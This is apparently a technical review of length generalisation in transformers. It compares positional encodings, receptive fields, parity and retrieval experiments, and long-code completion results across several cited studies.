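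### What a short receptive field guarantees

A theoretical receptive field no longer than the training length guarantees stable perplexity, as in Chi and colleagues' model with a window of 40 tokens. But a model with such a field will fail at parity on longer strings. If even one random bit falls outside the field, the answer is equally likely to be even or odd given the bits inside it, so training can't raise the model's accuracy above 50%.

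The strongest reply is that layers can carry information further than any single attention step, as in the secret-code tests with stacked windows. Chi and colleagues built RegularGPT on this principle. In its simplest version, each position in the first layer combines two neighbouring bits, the second layer combines results two places apart, the third four places apart, and so on. After n layers, a position can cover 2ⁿ bits, so 40 bits need six layers and 500 need nine. Every layer uses the same weights, so the model can use more layers for longer strings without further training. Each step only combines two partial answers, which the model was trained to do.

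The table gives average accuracy over three seeds on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, after training on strings of up to 40. In cycle navigation, the model tracks a position on a ring of five places, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

| Task | Recurrent network | Plain transformer | RegularGPT, combining 2 | RegularGPT, combining 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 98.9% | 50.1% | 100% | 88.7% |
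| Cycle navigation | 100% | 20.6% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Modular arithmetic | 100% | 20.3% | 82.6% | 20.5% |

RegularGPT attends narrowly in each layer, but its overall receptive field covers the entire string, so it doesn't contradict the 50% limit. Its depth has to grow with the input, however, and it must have learned to reuse its layers. On web text, a version that combined 32 positions per layer needed only two layers for its 512-token training sequences, which gave it a reach of 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity was 32 at 1,024 tokens and 792 at 2,048. The best version's perplexity was stable, rising from 26.4 at 512 tokens to 27.4 at 8,192, but KERPLE's was 24.7 at both lengths.

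### Why reading every bit is not enough

The plain transformer in that comparison could attend to the whole string, and its learned relative encoding didn't force it to favour recent tokens, but on long strings it did no better than guessing. Chi and colleagues think it learned to count the ones and then check whether the total was odd or even. This works only for totals that appeared in training. Training on 40-bit strings gives totals of at most 40, while a random 500-bit string contains about 250 ones.

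A second test supports this explanation. At the training lengths, the transformer was right 99.6% of the time when half the bits were 1s, but only 77.2% when 90% were 1s. Totals that high are rare in random training strings.

Chi and colleagues give opposite explanations in two papers for the failure on parity. The Sandwich paper attributes it to attention that favours recent tokens, and the RegularGPT paper attributes it to attention that is too broad. Both could be right, because a steep bias hides distant bits, whereas a flat one makes them available but lets the model rely on counting. Removing the bias would therefore not be enough to solve the task.

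*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer transformer that computes parity, with or without a causal mask, using a positional encoding that doesn't depend on the length of the string. The transformer architecture itself is therefore not the obstacle either. The encoding includes the logarithm of a token's position and its tenth power, unlike any encoding in common use. The paper proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

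### Five encodings on longer problems

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, tested whether models with different positional encodings could solve problems longer than those they were trained on. They compared sinusoidal encoding, rotary encoding, ALiBi, T5's learned bias and no positional encoding. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch for each of ten tasks, with three random seeds.

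Two of the tasks were copying and reversing lists of words. Six involved mathematics or reasoning, including addition, sorting and parity. The last two, SCAN and PCFG, were existing datasets. In SCAN, the model has to turn "jump twice and run left" into a sequence of actions. On the first eight tasks, the training problems had 1 to 20 items and the test problems had up to 40. An answer counted only if all of it was correct.

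Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On longer problems, the models without positional encoding were best overall, closely followed by those with T5's bias. ALiBi was in the middle, and rotary encoding was only slightly better than sinusoidal. Kazemnejad and colleagues summarise these results as average ranks, which show the order of the encodings but not how much accuracy each lost.

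Without a positional encoding, a model can get position information only from the causal mask. If a head attends equally to every token so far, and the start token has a value of 1 and the others 0, its output at position t is 1/t. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer can recover each token's position this way, and that later layers can use those positions to compute distances between tokens. The attention patterns of their trained models without a positional encoding were closest to those of models with T5's bias.

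They also trained models of about a billion parameters on computer code, with a context of 1,024 tokens. The rotary model's perplexity rose sharply beyond that length. The models with ALiBi and with no positional encoding did about equally well up to almost twice the training length, and beyond that ALiBi was more stable. So ALiBi did better than no encoding on perplexity but worse on the tasks, although the perplexity and task results come from models of different sizes trained on different data.

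According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, the mismatch arises because most dependencies in ordinary text are short, so a bias towards recent tokens is enough to keep perplexity steady.

Perplexity was still somewhat informative. At twice the training length, the four explicit encodings ranked in the same order by Chi and colleagues' perplexities as on these tasks: T5, ALiBi, rotary, sinusoidal, from best to worst. But ALiBi's perplexity on ArXiv rose by only 3% at that length, which gave little indication that it would do worse than T5's bias on most tasks.

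A short reach doesn't fully explain ALiBi's results either, because its flattest heads have soft windows far longer than a list of 40 items. Some heads could attend to the distant items, but the model didn't use those items as well as the models with T5's bias did.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

A model can also work around a short receptive field by writing intermediate results into the text. For parity, it can write each bit followed by the parity so far, so that 1101 becomes 11 10 00 11. Each new parity depends only on the previous one and the new bit, which are both within the last few tokens. Chi and colleagues describe earlier work that made transformers extrapolate on parity by combining written intermediate results with a bias towards recent tokens. The bias keeps the model from ignoring these results and counting all the 1s instead. The method is slow because the model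 has to write about two tokens for every bit, one after another.

These notes don't remove every long-distance dependency. If a user supplies a string of L bits and the model then writes the notes, the model has to read the kth bit from about L + k positions back. The intermediate results are close by, but the question gets further away as the model writes, as it did for the models with short windows on GSM8K.

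Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps models with each of the five encodings, training on problems of up to eight items. They varied which parts each step included, such as the calculation, the carried digit and a copy of the remaining input. The steps helped only with addition, whatever the encoding or format. A format that works for one task may therefore do nothing for another, and the choice of encoding still matters when the model writes out steps.

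On addition, they also measured how far back the models attended. The two best designs, no encoding and T5's bias, attended mostly to tokens that were either very close or very far away, which suits a task that needs both the current step and the original numbers. ALiBi models attended mainly to recent tokens, and rotary and sinusoidal models spread their attention more evenly. But nobody changed the attention pattern to test whether it affects accuracy.

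### What later studies changed

Later work has weakened the case for leaving out positional encoding. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found absolute positions more powerful than no encoding, both in theory and in experiments. It attributes the difference from Kazemnejad and colleagues' results to training. Their models were trained only on the first positions, so the later position vectors were untrained at test time. In the 2024 experiments, every position vector occurred in training, even though the problems were short. The paper also notes that a value of 1/t is a weaker signal than a separate vector for each position.

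*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) uses the same idea as a remedy. During training, its method assigns a short sequence random positions in increasing order from a much longer range, so a text of five tokens might get positions 3, 18, 40, 77 and 91. Across 15 algorithmic tasks and 6,000 trained models, this raised accuracy on unseen lengths by 12.0% on average.

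At a larger scale, *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compared TinyLlama, which uses rotary encoding, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model that has no positional encoding. The two models performed similarly up to the training length of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, the model without positional encoding deteriorated less but still failed eventually.

The results for rotary encoding depend heavily on the task. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* trained a two-layer transformer to output the token three places back, using sequences of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, accuracy was still 100% with rotary encoding but had fallen to 37% with learned absolute positions. The distance to the needed token is constant in this task, but when a model reverses a list, the distance grows by two with every word it writes, and longer lists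 require distances that never occurred in training.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) formalises this distinction in a theorem. A single head that relies on relative positions can generalise if and only if the distance it needs is the same at almost all positions far enough into the text, and the encoding can give that distance a strictly higher score than any other. Tasks that fail these conditions may still be solvable by matching content, for example by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it.

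Reported success also depends on how researchers combine results across seeds. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tests nine encodings at three model sizes and reports, for each configuration, the greatest length reached by any of its five seeds. This shows what a design can learn, but not how reliably. Best and average scores can differ substantially. The version of RegularGPT that combined three positions had a best parity score of 100% but an average of 88.7%.

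### Retrieval at thirty times the training length

Ta-Chung Chi's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Toward Length-Extrapolatable Transformers*, warns that perplexity may be an incomplete measure because natural language is highly localised. Its third part covers other tests and includes RegularGPT and the work on sharpening T5's attention. Neither of the two papers that part is based on trains ALiBi, KERPLE and Sandwich side by side on parity or retrieval, so they don't show directly how the encodings with stable perplexity would compare on these tasks.

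In their paper on T5, Chi and colleagues attribute ALiBi's poor retrieval to its short empirical receptive field. They chose T5 because its positional bias is more flexible. In Flan-T5-XL, one attention head's bias favours nearby tokens, while another's suppresses nearby tokens but not distant ones.

The experiments used three sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that follows instructions. The inputs were about 15,000 tokens long, and 512 tokens was taken as the training length. In line retrieval, the model must return the value for one of up to 680 keys. The table gives accuracy with the original and the sharpened attention.

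| Model | Longest passkey test | Sharpened | 680 lines | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 9% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 100% | 100% | 26% | 62% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 100% | 100% | 82% | 95% |

Sharpening doesn't extend the theoretical receptive field, because T5's encoder could already attend to the whole input. The improvement in Flan-T5-Large shows that, before sharpening, the model could attend to the passkey but mostly failed to use it.

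The results for Flan-T5-XL also suggest that a model can use distant text even when its perplexity is unstable. Without sharpening, Flan-T5-XL found every passkey at about 15,000 tokens, whereas a version of T5-XL adapted to ordinary language modelling had exploding perplexity on much shorter texts. This evidence is only suggestive because the two versions were trained further in different ways.

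Whether a model uses a passage depends on more than distance. Chi and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XL a question and 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model answered correctly 58.4% of the time when that document came first, 39.9% when it was in the middle and 54.8% when it came last. Sharpening raised these accuracies to 60.9%, 44.9% and 55.7%, helping most in the middle. Their explanation is that a passage in the middle competes for attention with long stretches of text on both sides.

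### Finding a fact by position or by content

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, study how models with a long receptive field use it. They distinguish retrieval by position, such as returning the third item in a list, from retrieval by content, such as finding the box that contains the hat. To tell which a model uses, they copy an internal vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, where the items are rearranged. The model is using position if the answer follows the item's place in the list, and content if it follows the item's name or a stored pointer to the answer.

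The comparison covered 22 open models from eight families, using 29 tasks. Thirteen models use the same rotary encoding in every layer, and nine vary it between layers. The ratio of position-based to content-based answers was at least 0.59 in all thirteen and at most 0.53 in all nine. The gap is narrow, but it held across models of very different sizes.

To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra tested three 665-million-parameter models from *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, all trained on the same amount of text. One has full attention and rotary encoding in every layer. The other two alternate full-attention layers with layers that have a 128-token window, and one of these two uses rotary encoding only in the windowed layers. The table gives results for the versions trained and tested at a length of 16K tokens.

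| Measure | Rotary, full attention | Windows, rotary in all layers | Windows, rotary only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of position to content | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Overall score on RULER | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return all values for one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Pick one key among four, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Pick one key among four, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

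Removing rotary encoding from the full-attention layers made the model rely more on content. It became much better at collecting all the relevant items but worse at choosing one item among similar ones. In the last two rows, each key consists of four words. When the four keys have two words in common, the model with rotary encoding only in its windows scores 27 points lower than the ordinary rotary model.

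A possible reason is that an item's place in a list is harder to recover from the internal vectors of the model with rotary encoding only in its windows. Classifiers reading these vectors identified the item's place 82.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary rotary model. They identified the item's name about 99% of the time in both models. The versions trained and tested at 32K tokens showed the same pattern.

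All three models can attend to the whole input, so their theoretical receptive fields don't explain the differences. A higher overall score on long texts, like stable perplexity, can hide worse performance on a particular kind of task. These tests don't measure length extrapolation, because no input exceeded the training length.

The controlled models also don't fully explain the results for the 22 open models. Gemma 3 uses rotary encoding in all its layers, with one base in the windowed layers and another in the full-attention layers, yet it is in the group that relies more on content. In the controlled comparison, adding windows while keeping rotary encoding in every layer did not increase reliance on content. Gemma's two bases or its training data may have done so.

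### Completing long code

Code depends on distant text more than ordinary prose does, since a line may use a function defined thousands of tokens earlier. *An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code* (Ghosh and Gupta, 2026) tested four rotary models on completing the next line of Python, C# and Java files, with inputs averaging about 3,100 tokens. It compared ordinary rotary encoding with methods that need no further training, including ReRoPE, which leaves distances under 512 tokens unchanged and compresses longer ones, and Xiao and colleagues' window with attention sinks.

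The models almost never produced exactly the right line. The highest exact-match score for any model, method and language was 0.85%. The table therefore gives the similarity between the generated and the correct Python code, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training length | Rotary | ReRoPE | Sinks and window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 2,048 | 8.9 | 19.3 | 12.7 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 2,048 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
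| Sheared-LLaMA, 1.3B | 4,096 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 4,096 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 18.5 |

Ghosh and Gupta conclude that ReRoPE works best on long code. It had the highest similarity in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. But at least three quarters of the inputs were shorter than 4,096 tokens, which is within Llama 2's training length, so Llama 2's large gain can't be due to extrapolation. Vicuna, which did have to extrapolate on most inputs, gained almost nothing on Python.

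The comparison also wrongly treats Paged Attention and FlashAttention as ways of extending the context. These methods only change how the software stores and computes attention, so they should give the same predictions as ordinary rotary encoding, apart from rounding. Yet TinyLlama's similarity on Python was 2.3 with Paged Attention and 8.9 without it, so differences in the software or its settings must have affected the scores.

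Ghosh and Gupta also did not run the models on only the most recent code, so a higher similarity could come from better use of the last few hundred tokens. Chi and colleagues included this control when they tested T5 on code, and the longer input helped only a little.
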